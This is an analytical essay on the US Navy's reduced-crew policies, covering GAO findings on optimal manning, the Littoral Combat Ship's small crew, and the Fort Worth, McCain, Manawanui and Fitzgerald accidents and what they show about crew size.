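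The Navy also cut a second allowance from 30 to 15 percent. It covered time spent walking to the job and fetching and returning tools, manuals and materials. GAO did not explain how the two allowances combine. If both applied to all 5,000 hours, the requirement would fall by 22 to 28 percent, depending on whether the Navy adds or multiplies the percentages. GAO published only the combined effect of the new standards and optimal manning, so it is not clear how much each contributed to the actual reduction.

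Navy officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to lower crew requirements to the number of positions the Navy already funded. They considered the old requirements too high because cruisers and destroyers had always operated with fewer sailors than those requirements specified. This is some evidence that the ships could go to sea with smaller crews, but a ship can also operate for years while its crew postpones repairs and sleeps too little. The Navy had not done the job analysis or engineering studies needed to tell whether a crew was large enough or was falling behind in these ways.

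Officials also cited a 2001 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy, as evidence that the workweek could be longer. The study used data from only one ship and advised against using its results to lengthen the workweek on other ships. The Navy's own auditors reported in 2005 that the changes lacked verifiable support. The Navy replied that it had requested funds for a proper study, but by April 2010 GAO could find no evidence that anyone had carried it out.

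The new standards were meant to lower the requirement to match existing funding, but funding then fell as well. In 2001, the Navy funded 345 of the 383 enlisted positions that an average cruiser required, or 90 percent. In 2004, it funded all 308 required positions. Because the Navy had lowered the requirement, its records no longer showed a shortage that might have served as a warning, even though an average cruiser had 37 fewer funded positions than in 2001.

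### Less training and less help from ashore

While reducing crews, the Navy also shortened the training sailors received before joining a ship. New officers had attended a six-month course with instructors, simulators and patrol craft, where they learned navigation, ship handling and engineering. In January 2003, the Navy replaced it with six computer discs for officers to study aboard their first ship, followed later by three weeks at a school ashore. Officials estimated that the change saved about $50 million a year. In 2004, the Navy also replaced separate classroom courses for enlisted engineers with a common, partly computer-based course, and cut their average training time from 101 days to 71.

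The Navy measured cost and speed but rarely measured how well people could do their jobs afterwards. In its one direct comparison, engineering students who took the new course retained more knowledge than those who took the old one. This is evidence for the change, but the Navy ran the test only once and did not retest the students after they joined their ships.

Many leaders on the 11 ships told GAO that people trained by computer needed more teaching when they came aboard, and that smaller crews had fewer people to teach them. Senior enlisted sailors said they were closely supervising, or doing themselves, jobs that junior sailors had once done alone. One officer compared the computer courses to learning to fix a car by searching the internet instead of working on one. In 2009, the Naval Inspector General found similar complaints across the fleet, and found that people taking the courses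 mainly wanted to finish them quickly.

GAO could not determine whether sailors took longer to qualify for their watches after the Navy changed their training. The Navy had no baseline from before the changes, and ships had submitted only 6 percent of the monthly qualification records due in 2005. By 2009, they were submitting 69 percent, which GAO still considered too low to support any conclusion.

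Shore help with repairs also declined during these years. In 2004, the Navy merged its shore repair workshops with other organizations into seven regional centers, whose staff then shrank. Crews told GAO that the centers offered fewer services and that some of the work had shifted to the ships. The Naval Research Advisory Committee, however, had expected small crews to need extensive shore support.

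The cuts made one another worse. With shorter courses and smaller workshops, ships had to finish the teaching and do more of the repairs themselves, and both jobs required experienced sailors with time to spare. If a fifth of a crew leaves and the work stays the same, each remaining sailor has 25 percent more to do. If the work also grows by a tenth, each has nearly 38 percent more. Automation and better procedures may have removed some of this work, as they did on the Yorktown, but the Navy later acknowledged that it had not achieved all the workload reductions it expected.

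A small crew could respond by working longer hours, training newcomers more slowly or postponing maintenance. All three weaken oversight, because tired sailors notice less, poorly trained sailors understand less of what they notice, and neglected equipment fails more often and gives more false readings. A crew may operate this way for a long time before any of this leads to an accident.

### What inspections and accidents showed

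Sailors consistently believed that the cuts were harming their ships. Because they have an interest in larger crews, GAO looked for independent evidence in inspection results and accident records.

The Navy's Board of Inspection and Survey examines the hull, machinery and equipment of each ship about every five years. GAO found no specific trend of decline in the inspection results. But crews and shore officials said ships could no longer prepare for these inspections with only their own crews, as they once had. Sailors from other ships and people from shore establishments were now coming aboard beforehand to help with maintenance and preservation work.

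This outside help made the inspections a poor test of optimal manning. A ship could pass after extra people had worked on it, even if its own crew could not keep it in that condition for five years. Lending sailors to a ship due for inspection also took them away from their own ships. GAO could not tell how much the help had affected the results, so the lack of a trend in them is weak evidence that the smaller crews were coping.

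From 2003 to 2007, inspectors found 1 of the 59 cruisers and destroyers they inspected unfit for sustained combat operations, their most serious verdict. In 2008 and 2009, they gave 6 of 26 the same verdict. GAO considered the numbers too small to establish a trend.

If the seven unfit verdicts had fallen at random among all 85 inspections, the chance of at least six falling in the last 26 would have been about 0.3%. This overstates the evidence, because the dividing point between the years was chosen after seeing the results. The inspected ships also differed in age and use. The increase came when the crews actually aboard were at their smallest, which fits the sailors' complaints, but two bad years are not enough to show that the crew cuts caused it.

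Accident records were even less informative. GAO counted mishaps that involved serious injury or at least $200,000 in damage. These ships had one in fiscal year 2001, seven in 2006, three in each of the next two years, and seven in 2009. GAO saw no definite trend and did not examine the causes of each case. With 77 cruisers and destroyers in service by the end of the period, the yearly counts were so small that even a large change in the risk to each ship could go undetected.

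Destroyer crews said they had been able to take on supplies from another ship at sea through two stations at once, but now had enough people for only one. Each transfer took longer as a result, and the two large ships had to steam dangerously close together throughout.

### The reversal

In February 2010, before GAO published its findings, a panel led by retired vice admiral Phillip Balisle reported to the Navy on the condition of the surface fleet. The panel concluded that readiness had declined and that no single decision was to blame. The Navy had cut crews, training and maintenance largely separately to improve efficiency, and the effects had accumulated. This conclusion was the judgment of experienced officers rather than the result of a controlled comparison, but it explained how changes that each seemed acceptable could together do serious damage.

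The Navy accepted GAO's recommendations that June and agreed to study the standard workweek. It asked that the study account for the time sailors spent giving and receiving training. But it wanted to count only the maintenance that crews were required to do themselves, and leave out work that shore organizations lacked the money to do. With that limit, the study could miss some of the extra work that crews said had shifted to them from shore.

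The Navy concluded in 2010 that optimal manning had harmed readiness and began to restore positions. Recovery could not be immediate because new recruits could not replace experienced technicians and postponed repairs still had to be done. In its 2017 review of crew sizes, GAO dated the optimal manning period from 2003 to 2012 and described the crews as only partially restored.

That review also found that personnel costs had fallen for most classes of ship, as the advocates had promised, but higher maintenance costs offset the savings. The total cost of operating and supporting the ships rose during the optimal manning period, and so did the maintenance backlog. The Naval Research Advisory Committee defined a crew as optimal only if it minimizes total cost, and GAO's figures do not show that the Navy had found that minimum.

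These figures do not prove that smaller crews caused the higher costs. Navy officials blamed the crew cuts, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not separate their effects. Costs and backlogs kept growing for most ship classes after the program ended. This suggests that crew size was not the only cause, but it could also have happened because neglected equipment kept deteriorating and became more expensive to repair.

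The Navy changed its method of calculating crew sizes more slowly than it changed the crews themselves. It agreed in 2010 to study its standard workweek, but in 2017 GAO criticized it for using an outdated workweek and not counting work in port. The Navy did not correct these weaknesses until 2019.

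## The Littoral Combat Ship, designed for a core crew of 40, 2004–2026

Under optimal manning, the Navy took sailors off ships it had designed for larger crews. For the Littoral Combat Ship (LCS), a program that began in 2004, it chose a small crew first and planned the ship, its maintenance and its training around that crew. The ship works in shallow water near coasts and carries equipment for one of three missions: fighting small boats, clearing mines or hunting submarines. The Navy bought two versions, Freedom and Independence, from different builders.

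The early goal was a core crew of 15 to 50, according to a Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Douangaphaivong. The Navy settled on 40, plus 15 to 20 specialists to run the mission equipment. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) compares this with about 170 sailors on a frigate and 250 on a destroyer.

Forty sailors could not do the work of 170, so the Navy moved much of it off the ship. Contractors would fly in to do most of the preventive maintenance. Staff ashore would handle administration, so the ship carried no administrative personnel. Sailors would arrive fully trained, so the ship, unlike the Yorktown, had no training department.

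Three crews took turns on two ships, one of which was overseas. In a typical year, a crew would train ashore for four months, serve on a ship in the United States for four, and deploy for four.

The design also made a wrong estimate hard to correct. The Navy's requirements allowed at most 50 core sailors, and adding bunks for more would take significant design changes.

### USS Freedom in Singapore, 2013

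Internal Navy reports warned in 2012, before the first ship deployed, that a core crew of 40 would be tired and overworked. The Navy therefore added ten core sailors and three junior officers to USS Freedom before it left for Singapore in March 2013.

The larger crew still averaged only about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, and sailors in engineering and operations averaged less. Earlier studies had found about the same amount of sleep in crews of 40. Navy officials replied that sailors at sea don't expect eight hours and may choose free time over sleep. However, the standard exists to protect safety, morale and retention.

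Some of the extra capacity went to training that the plan had assumed was finished. Some of the ten added sailors were juniors with little experience at sea, and more experienced shipmates had to teach them. The original crew members were also still training and accounted for more than half of the instruction. Training averaged about an hour a day per sailor, which for a crew of 50 is 350 hours a week, or the full workload of five sailors in the Navy's standard 70-hour week.

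Breakdowns took more time, and sailors told GAO that they slept much less when major equipment failed, especially the diesel generators. The contractors also created work for the crew. About 90 percent of the spaces holding combat systems were sensitive, so a sailor had to escort contractors there even for battery changes and filter cleaning. Contractors could not complete some checks because the parts or tools had not arrived. Different contractors often came each month, and sailors had to teach them the job and sometimes repair what they broke.

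Freedom's core crew relied on others aboard to help run the ship. The 19 specialists for the surface warfare equipment also stood watches and maintained engines. Contractors who sailed with the ship served as additional senior engineers, and members of the engineering department said the ship would not have gotten under way without them. In practice, more than 70 people ran the ship. The arrangement worked because all 19 specialists had skills that matched jobs in the core crew. Only three or four of the 20 positions in the planned mine-clearing team overlapped with core crew jobs, and only one of the 15 in the anti-submarine team did.

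The ship lost 55 mission days to mechanical problems and cut short two exercises. It spent 35 percent of its time in the region under way and 58 percent in port in Singapore, while other ships deployed to the region typically spent about 20 percent in port. Both the breakdowns and the maintenance plan kept it in port. Under the plan, the ship returned every 25 days for a five-day visit by about 30 contractors, and every 120 days for two weeks of work by 60 to 70.

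Some of the automation did reduce work. The ship's air compressors had often failed before the deployment, but during it sensors monitored them constantly, and the Navy replaced them before they broke down.

### Why the small crew did not make the ship cheap

GAO compared the Navy's estimates of what each type of ship costs over its life, in 2014 dollars. The last column below shows GAO's operating and support figures divided by each ship's expected years of service. A small crew should lower operating and support costs most directly.

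| | Approximate crew, without aircrew | Total cost per year | Operating and support per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frigate | 170 | $54 million | $34 million |
| LCS with mission equipment | 55–60 | $79 million | $50 million |
| Destroyer | 250 | $88 million | $48 million |

The Defense Department called the comparison unfair. It said the records for the older ships omitted some software and modernization spending, and the frigates' records covered only their later years of service, when the Navy had learned to run them cheaply.

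The LCS figure was probably too low as well. The Navy gave its estimate for the ship itself, without mission equipment, only a 10 percent chance of being high enough. It made that estimate in 2011, before it added ten sailors to each crew and raised the planned shore staff from 271 to 862.

GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) reports that the estimated cost of operating and supporting 35 ships for 25 years rose from $38 billion in 2011 to over $60 billion in 2018, after adjusting for inflation, or from about $43 million to $69 million per ship per year. The Navy had saved on sailors but was paying other people to do much of their work. Maintenance made up 62 percent of what it spent on operating and supporting the ships themselves from 2009 to 2019. On conventional ships, the Naval Research Advisory Committee had found that personnel made up 51 percent.

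### The engineering failures of 2015 and 2016

Within a year, the class had five prominent engineering failures. Two came from crew errors, two from poor construction or repair, and one from the ship's design. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)/Frigate Program* (2016) listed the propulsion problems among the reasons the program was controversial.

USS Milwaukee had both kinds of problems. During its sea trials in the summer of 2015, someone improperly turned on an engine in port, and the repairs delayed the trials, according to Defense News' *In Singapore, Another US Navy LCS Is Sidelined With Machinery Problems* (2016). On December 11, soon after the ship entered service, its gears failed at sea, and the Navy towed it more than 40 nautical miles to port in Virginia, gCaptain reported. Naval Today's *First problems of US Navy's LCS showing?* (2016) attributes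 the breakdown to metal debris in the gear system's filters. A larger crew might have noticed the debris sooner, but it could not have prevented a manufacturing or design fault.

A month later, USS Fort Worth damaged the same kind of gears in Singapore. The Navy said the two incidents were unrelated.

### How Fort Worth's gears ran without oil

Combining gears let the ship use different combinations of its diesel and gas turbine engines, and the gears need a constant flow of oil. U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Command Investigation into the Combining Gear Casualty on Board USS Fort Worth* (2016) describes in detail how two experienced engineers ran the gears without oil.

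On January 12, 2016, the crew had to test both main diesels after repairs, before a planned voyage to Hong Kong. One sailor started the engines from a panel in the machinery room while a watchstander supervised from the control station. The oil system for the gears was off. When the crew prepares to leave port, it normally starts that system six hours before the diesels, and neither engineer could recall ever having started a diesel without the oil already running.

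An interlock would have blocked the start if they had used the control station, but the panel in the machinery room had no interlock. The sailor had the written procedure open, which included a check of the oil pumps, but did not mark off the steps and rushed through the display screens. One screen showed "Lube Oil Pump Off" in green, which the sailor may have taken to mean that the pump was on. The watchstander checked that the engines were ready to start but overlooked the status of the gears on the same page.

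The port engine started at about 2:21 p.m. A minute later, the temperature of one bearing in the port gear rose from about 100 to 264 degrees Fahrenheit in 48 seconds. The watchstander saw the alarms but could not hear them because someone had turned the volume down too far. The system logged more than 200 events in 17 minutes, but the screens the watchstander was using showed only the latest four.

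The watchstander looked for a cause. The output shafts were still, the clutches were open and the oil temperature looked normal, so the watchstander blamed a bad connector or a recently changed circuit card. A bad connector had caused a hot-bearing alarm in the port gear four weeks earlier, and the same watchstander had responded to it correctly. The watchstander also did not know that a running diesel turns part of the gear even when the clutch is open. The captain reported not knowing this either, and the training guides did not mention it.

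At 2:27, the sailor in the machinery room started the starboard engine, and soon the starboard gear overheated too. Both engines ran until 2:37. The investigating officer concluded that starting the emergency procedure for a hot bearing at the first alarm would have limited the damage to the port gear and spared the starboard gear. The watchstander had the authority to act and about five minutes to do so before the second engine started, but misunderstood the alarm.

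Afterwards, another engineer came into the control station, saw alarms from both gears and went to reread the procedure. The crew then realized what had happened. The ship was initially expected to be out of service for 10 to 14 months, and Machinery Lubrication, citing CNN, reported a repair estimate of $23 million. The U.S. Navy's *USS Fort Worth Departs Singapore for San Diego* (2016) reports that the ship left for San Diego that August, after inspections and sea trials with a new crew.

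### Training, pressure and crew size

The crew had arrived poorly prepared. It passed its engineering certification only conditionally, on the fifth attempt, while the other crews that served on Fort Worth during the deployment had needed two or three. The assessors recommended that the crew practice under supervision on a working ship before deploying, but no suitable ship was available in the United States. The crew had spent only about three weeks at sea in 2015 before deploying, because its assigned ship had gone into dry dock. Several senior enlisted sailors had skipped courses, including one on reduction gears, to join the crew sooner. The squadron that took charge of the crew in Singapore never received formal notice of the five attempts.

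These were partly effects of the small-crew design. Other ships have their own engineering training teams, but the LCS crew was too small to form one. Under the rotation plan, a crew could also lose most of its practice at sea if one ship went in for repairs.

The engineers were also under pressure. In the week before, they had cleaned up a fuel leak, repaired generators and worked through a long list of defects found by visiting inspectors. The sailor who started the engines normally followed procedures but "was going so fast trying to catch everything up." In an anonymous survey after the accident, nine of ten enlisted sailors said they felt overwhelmed, though the sample was small and the accident may have affected their answers.

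The Navy's reviewers disagreed about whether crew size mattered. The investigating officer found that staffing shortfalls had not contributed, because the engineering department had filled every position in the plan. But the plan itself could have called for too few people, and the officer also thought that more engineers would ease the workload. A second investigation noted that only two engineering watchstanders were on duty at a time, so a mistake was less likely to be caught than on other ships, where most stations have several layers of supervision.

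Vice Admiral Thomas Rowden, who commanded the Navy's surface forces in the Pacific, blamed individuals for ignoring standards that sailors follow on every ship. Admiral Scott Swift, the commander of the Pacific Fleet, agreed that failure to follow procedure was the main cause. But he also ordered a review of the number of engineering watchstanders, because even routine work needs someone to back up the watch.

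More people would not necessarily have helped. Another crew member was in the machinery room during the start and saw the open procedure, but did not check whether the sailor was following it. An interlock on the local panel would have prevented the start even if nobody noticed the mistake, and the commander of the Seventh Fleet recommended adding one. The crew did make an error, but as on the Yorktown, the machinery also lacked a safeguard that could have blocked it.

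### The 2016 review

In February 2016, the head of the Navy ordered a 60-day review of the program. That May, the review's report made ten recommendations, which changed most of the original crewing plan.

The Navy switched from three crews for every two ships to two crews, called Blue and Gold, for each deploying ship. The two crews swap every four to five months. U.S. Pacific Fleet expected this to make maintenance responsibilities clearer, since the same people would keep returning to the same ship. It also expected three of every four ships to be available for deployment, instead of one of every two.

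The Navy merged the core crew of 50 with the mission specialists into a single crew of about 70, close to the number who had run Freedom in 2013. It also assigned each ship to one mission. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, noted that this abandoned the original idea of swapping equipment between ships as needed.

The merged crew of 70 is about 17 to 27 percent larger than the 55 to 60 sailors first planned. Each deploying ship has two such crews, or 140 sailors in total, not far below the 170 on a frigate. The comparison is imperfect because a ship with two crews can stay overseas longer than a ship with one.

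To give crews more practice, the Navy planned six training ships, each with a permanent crew of experienced LCS sailors. Crews would have two weeks to hand over a ship overseas. Fort Worth's last handover before the accident took less than a week and did not include the required demonstration at sea. USNI News (2016) reported that the first four ships of the class would stay in the United States for testing.

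By early 2021, the Navy had carried out eight of the ten recommendations, according to GAO. Officials said the merged crews were more stable and felt more responsible for their ships. The Navy had identified four of the six training ships and was still waiting for the builders to deliver the other two.

Maintenance was harder to change. The Navy wanted teams of its own sailors to take over 95 percent of the routine and intermediate repairs that contractors did on the ships, but it had not decided how many teams it needed or what they would do. It also lacked some of the technical data for systems such as the gas turbines, steering and waterjets, because the manufacturers owned the data and the Navy had originally decided to rely on contractors for maintenance.

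Replacing a missing sailor also remained difficult. Each LCS sailor must be qualified for several jobs, so one absence leaves several jobs uncovered. Few people elsewhere have the right combination of skills. One of the two LCS squadrons had several unexpected vacancies on two deployed ships in a single year.

As of February 2021, the Navy planned to retire the first four ships and keep 31, with 25 available to deploy and six for training. GAO's 2022 report found that the ships had often had problems on deployments. Tests had raised doubts about whether they could defend themselves, and essential equipment failed too often. GAO warned that they would still need protection from larger warships in combat.

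### Crew size or immature machinery?

The Navy defended the small crew by arguing that unreliable machinery had made it look worse than it was. In 2014, officials said later ships would have better equipment, so their crews would spend less time on repairs and sleep more. This defense is strong for failures that no crew could have prevented, such as the debris in Milwaukee's gears. It also applies to the delayed mission equipment, because a larger crew would not have finished developing it. The Navy had expected all three sets to be ready by 2010, but two were still not ready in February 2021.

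The defense is harder to test when it comes to fatigue. Fort Worth's engineers were overworked, but its troublesome generators were the same model as Freedom's, and later ships had upgraded ones. Its experience therefore does not show how a small crew would fare with better machinery. But GAO was still reporting high failure rates years later, so the expected improvement was incomplete at best.

The small crew and the equipment failures also make each other worse. Suppose a breakdown adds 400 hours of work in a week. Shared equally, that is ten extra hours for each sailor in a crew of 40, but less than two and a half in a crew of 170. In practice, the extra work falls mainly on engineers. Forty sailors might have been enough if the equipment had rarely failed, and a larger crew might have been less exhausted by the same failures.

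To separate these causes, the Navy would have had to run similar ships with crews of different sizes, or the same crew with old and improved machinery. The closest comparison is between crews of 40 and Freedom's crew of 50, which slept no more. But some of the extra sailors were untrained and the ship was breaking down often, so this result doesn't show that adding sailors was useless. Navy leaders found them useful enough for maintenance and watches that they made the increase permanent while Freedom was still deployed.

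## Accidents in which crews misread the controls or could not contain the damage, 2017–2024

The Littoral Combat Ship broke down so often that it is hard to tell whether its crew was too small. The destroyer USS John S. McCain is a clearer test because its steering and engines were working when it collided with a tanker in August 2017. It had a crew of 280, with 14 people on watch on the bridge. They soon noticed that the ship was not responding to the helm, but nobody worked out why in time to avoid the collision.

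### Three minutes on the McCain's bridge

Before dawn on August 21, the McCain entered the Singapore Strait, one of the busiest shipping lanes in the world, on its way to a port visit. The destroyer was overtaking slower ships at about 20 knots, covering its own length every 15 seconds. The tanker Alnic MC was ahead and slightly to the left.

One sailor controlled both the rudder and the engines from the helm, a station on a touch-screen console. The station beside it, the lee helm, could take over either job. Three other stations could take over the steering, including aft steering, near the stern.

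The times and headings below come mainly from the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau's *Collision between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), the official Singaporean investigation. A falling heading means the ship is turning left.

| Time (a.m.) | Heading | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:19 | 230° | The captain sees the helmsman struggling to steer and adjust speed together, and orders the lee helmsman to take over the throttles. |
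| 5:20:40 | | Steering control moves to the lee helm as well. Nobody notices. |
| 5:21 | 228° | The helmsman reports a loss of steering. The tanker is less than 0.3 nautical miles away. |
| 5:22 | 216° | The captain orders 10 knots, and 40 seconds later 5 knots. At first only the left propeller slows. |
| 5:23 | 194° | Aft steering takes control, the bridge takes it back, and aft steering takes it again. |
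| 5:23:43 | 177° | The rudder is now to the right, and the turn has nearly stopped. |
| 5:23:58 | | The tanker's bow hits the left side of the destroyer. |

The collision flooded one sleeping compartment in less than a minute. Ten sailors died there, and 48 others needed medical treatment.

The ship turned because of several small, unintended inputs. The helmsman had been holding the rudder 1 to 4 degrees to the right to stay on course, according to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* (October 2017). When control moved to the lee helm, the rudder returned to center and the ship began to swing left.

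Uneven thrust then made the turn sharper. The two throttles were normally "ganged," so that moving one moved both, but the system uncoupled them when control passed to a new station, and the sailor there had to couple them again. The lee helmsman did not realize this and slowed only the left propeller. The right propeller stayed at its 20-knot setting for another 68 seconds and pushed the bow further left.

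The sailors in aft steering added to the problem when they took control for the second time with their rudder setting at 33 degrees left. The Singaporean investigators attributed this setting to a steering test the sailors had just done. The US Navy said the helmsman in aft steering had failed to check the setting before taking over.

### How the crew lost steering that still worked

The McCain's crew made a mode error, acting on a false belief about which setting or station controls the machine. The helmsman turned a wheel that no longer moved the rudder and reasonably concluded that the steering had failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) concluded that steering control was available the whole time. Someone on watch had accidentally transferred it to another station while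 moving the throttles.

The accident was possible because the ship was in backup manual mode, in which any station can take control by itself. The computer-assisted modes guard against this mistake by requiring people at both stations to act before control passes from one to the other. According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the NTSB's full report, the captain ordered backup manual mode at 4:36 a.m., thinking it gave a more direct connection to the steering. Captains of other destroyers also preferred this mode for reliability, although the Navy's written guidance treated a computer-assisted mode as normal.

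It is still unclear who moved the steering. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate of the watch, who supervised the enlisted sailors on the bridge, both told investigators that they had been moving only the throttles.

The crew could have recovered without knowing any of this. The first step in the ship's emergency procedure for a loss of steering was to press an override button at the helm. The NTSB found that pressing it would have restored control and probably prevented the collision. The helmsman believed the button sent control to aft steering. The officer of the deck skipped the step, thinking the ship was already in the mode the button would select. Nobody checked whether the steering had failed, so the crew went on to the rest of the procedure. The repeated transfers of steering control between the bridge and the stern probably confused them further.

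None of the 14 people on watch noticed the mismatched throttles for over a minute, even though NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see the displays of propeller speed from almost anywhere on the bridge. If each person had only a 20 percent chance of noticing, independent of the others, at least one would notice 96 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁴). They probably missed the mismatch because they were all attending to the same supposed steering failure, and none of them was watching how the lee helmsman carried out orders.

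The NTSB also concluded that the touch-screen design made the crew's errors more likely, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. The Navy later decided to replace the touch-screen throttles with physical ones.

### A full bridge of tired and inexperienced people

The helmsman had joined the Navy in February 2017 and qualified for the job seven weeks before the collision. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had a different console. The captain had signed the boatswain's mate's qualification card on the day the sailor arrived. Sailors could qualify without showing that they could transfer control between stations, and the ship's written procedures did not explain how to do it.

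Even the officer in charge of the training standards did not understand how to transfer steering. U.S. Pacific Fleet stated that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the second-in-command, had proper training in using the console when the steering failed.

The 14 people on watch were also tired. They had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24, and the NTSB singled out the lee helmsman as acutely fatigued.

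The ship did have better-qualified people. Navy crews entering a port or a narrow channel normally call up a "sea and anchor detail," an extra team specially qualified in navigation and ship handling. It would have put an expert helmsman and a qualified engineer at the two stations involved. The navigator, the operations officer and the second-in-command had recommended calling the team early. According to the Naval Safety Command's *This Day in Naval Safety History*, the captain scheduled it for 6 a.m., about 40 minutes after the ship entered the strait, to give the crew more rest. The US Navy concluded that the collision would have been unlikely with the team in place.

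That conclusion is plausible, because the sequence started with the helmsman's difficulty doing two jobs. But a count of 280 sailors doesn't show how many specialists were available at a given time. The captain had to choose between letting them sleep so they would be rested later and having them on the bridge right away.

The tanker had a crew of 24. Three were on bridge duty, two fewer than company rules required in the strait. The NTSB concluded that more people on the bridge would probably not have changed the outcome, because the tanker's captain could not have recognized the danger in time to avoid it.

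### What the Navy's reviews blamed

The McCain's collision was the fourth serious accident to a Navy ship in the Western Pacific that year. The Antietam had run aground, the cruiser USS Lake Champlain had hit a fishing boat, and the destroyer USS Fitzgerald had collided with a container ship. The US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) looked for causes common to all four.

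The reviewers traced much of the trouble to a shrinking fleet taking on a growing number of missions. These took up time that ships based in Japan needed for training and maintenance. The ships usually completed their missions, which headquarters took as proof that its decisions had been sound. The reviewers also blamed a "can do" culture in which officers and crews talked themselves into shortcuts.

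On personnel, the executive summary lists gaps in qualification and proficiency rather than in numbers. This fits the McCain, whose bridge was full. But a shortage of people can also lower proficiency, because a ship may fill its watches with borrowed or newly qualified sailors. The reviewers also reprinted the summary and recommendations of the 2010 Balisle panel, which had warned about the combined effect of the Navy's separate cuts.

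The Singaporean investigators reported that the U.S. Navy, concerned about workload, was considering larger crews. They said it had also begun to replace watch schedules of five hours on and ten off, which shift a sailor's sleep to a different time each day.

The Secretary of the Navy also ordered a Strategic Readiness Review, led by the defense adviser Michael Bayer and the retired admiral Gary Roughead. In their December 2017 report, Bayer and Roughead concluded that, over decades, Navy leaders had accepted one departure from their own standards after another until the departures seemed normal. Like the Balisle panel, they described risks that built up slowly across the institution.

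Both explanations are hard to test. The Comprehensive Review focused on ships that had accidents, and it noted that most of the fleet's work went safely. Other crews were presumably also tired and short of training but had no collisions. The reviews make a good case that these conditions raised the risk, but they cannot show by how much, or how much of the increase came from crew size.

### An autopilot that stayed on

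New Zealand lost a ship because of a similar misunderstanding seven years later. On October 5, 2024, HMNZS Manawanui was mapping the seabed close to a reef in Samoa. The ship steered with azimuth thrusters, propellers that swivel to push in any direction. The officer of the watch could control them by hand or let the autopilot hold a heading, and the crew switched between the two during the survey.

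The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructed the events from the ship's voyage recorder. At 6:11 p.m. the officer turned onto a heading toward the reef, and about two minutes later the ship was back in autopilot. At 6:14:47 the officer tried to turn right, away from the land, but the thrusters kept to the old heading. The officer asked for a sharper turn and more power and told the supervisor that there was "no steering to starboard." At 6:16:43 the officer ordered the thrusters to push backward. They kept pushing forward, now with more power, and the ship sped up from about 6 knots to 10.7. It struck the reef at 6:17:59.

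The ship grounded 3 minutes and 12 seconds after the first failed turn, almost the same as the time between the McCain's reported loss of steering and its collision. The remedy was equally simple, because the first step in the emergency procedure for a thruster failure was to take the ship out of autopilot, which would have restored control even though the thrusters had not failed.

The officer, a supervisor, a lookout and a survey operator were on watch on the bridge, where two others were discussing the survey. The captain and several experienced officers arrived around the time of the grounding. The autopilot stayed on for almost ten more minutes until someone asked, with the ship already stuck, "do you want to take it out of auto now?"

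Gaps in training do not fully explain the error. The supervisor and the captain both lacked a required endorsement, which certifies that an officer understands that ship's systems, but the officer of the watch and two of the officers who came to help had one. After the first people on the scene described a ship that would not respond, the newcomers worked on that problem, trying backup controls, bow thrusters and anchors.

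The ship had reported 20 personnel deficiencies in a crew of 45, which the court considered high. The court listed "hollowness," or gaps in personnel throughout the organization, among twelve contributing factors. For example, the sailor who planned the survey lacked the right qualification. Fatigue, which mattered on the McCain, was not a factor in the grounding.

The Manawanui's crew then had to judge how badly the ship was damaged. They searched it and found no flooding inside. But the hull was largely double, and the ship had no tubes for measuring the water in its outer tanks. The captain decided to abandon ship, and all 75 people aboard got off safely. The court concluded that the decision was right, because the ship had reached the limit at which people could safely leave. The ship later caught fire, capsized and sank.

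### How the Fitzgerald's crew saved their ship

USS Fitzgerald, a destroyer of the same class as the McCain, collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan at 1:30 a.m. on June 17, 2017. The crew missed much of the nearby traffic. Three ships were approaching from the right, but the lookouts were watching only the left. The radar operators had not tuned their equipment properly, and the supervisors did not use the system that shows commercial ships' positions.

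Under optimal manning, the Navy had stopped posting lookouts on both sides in typical conditions. The Navy's report does not connect the missing lookout to that policy, and another lookout may not have prevented the collision. The junior officer of the deck saw the Crystal ten minutes before the collision and recommended slowing down two minutes later. The officer of the deck, who thought the Crystal would pass 1,500 yards away, replied that slowing would complicate the picture of the surrounding traffic. Other people on watch also noticed mistakes but did not press the point.

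The Crystal's bow tore a hole of about 13 by 17 feet below the waterline. Thirty-five sailors were in the sleeping compartment next to the hole, and survivors estimated that the compartment almost filled within 30 to 60 seconds. Seven sailors died. The War Zone's *Navy Releases Harrowing Report on Fitzgerald Collision, Begins Punishing Sailors* quotes the Navy's later inquiry, which found that no damage control could have stopped the compartment from flooding completely in the first two minutes, so even a larger crew could not have kept the water out.

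The crew could still stop the water from spreading. At general quarters, a destroyer of this class has three teams of about 20 people, each working from a repair locker, a store of emergency equipment. The lockers are in the forward, middle and rear parts of the ship. The forward team was closest to the flooding, but the supervisors could not contact it by any means, so they gave its work to the middle team.

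The sailors pumped out several spaces, braced a damaged passageway and plugged the openings around cables. One of the ship's three portable pumps seized, and in some places they used buckets and mops. Meanwhile other sailors had different emergencies:

- Three people were trapped in the sonar control room, with water above them and a blocked passage outside.
- The captain was hanging from the side of the ship in a wrecked cabin. Five sailors broke open the door, and three others tied themselves together with a belt to reach the captain.
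- The bridge could no longer steer, so the crew steered from the stern. One sailor who had escaped the flooded compartment stood a 15-hour watch there.

Vice Admiral Joseph Aucoin, who commanded the Seventh Fleet, said afterward that the Fitzgerald had nearly sunk, Kelly reported for Reuters. Water levels were steady by about 9:15 a.m. A rescue team from another destroyer brought an extra pump around noon, more than ten hours after the collision. The ship reached port that evening, partly under its own power.

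This is the strongest evidence from these accidents for keeping a large crew. Three full repair teams take about 60 people, not counting those who steer, run the engines or treat the wounded. The Littoral Combat Ship's original core crew was 40. A smaller ship has fewer compartments to protect, but a single breach may damage a larger share of it.

The Fitzgerald collision also bears on an argument from the Smart Ship trial. The Yorktown's captain had defended cutting the damage control organization almost in half because sensors could report where the damage was. The collision cut power to the forward part of the Fitzgerald, and the crew fell back on handheld radios and on phones that need no electricity. Early reports described two holes of different sizes, and someone had to work out that they were the same hole. Sensors might have helped if they had kept working, but people would still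 have been needed to carry pumps and open jammed doors.

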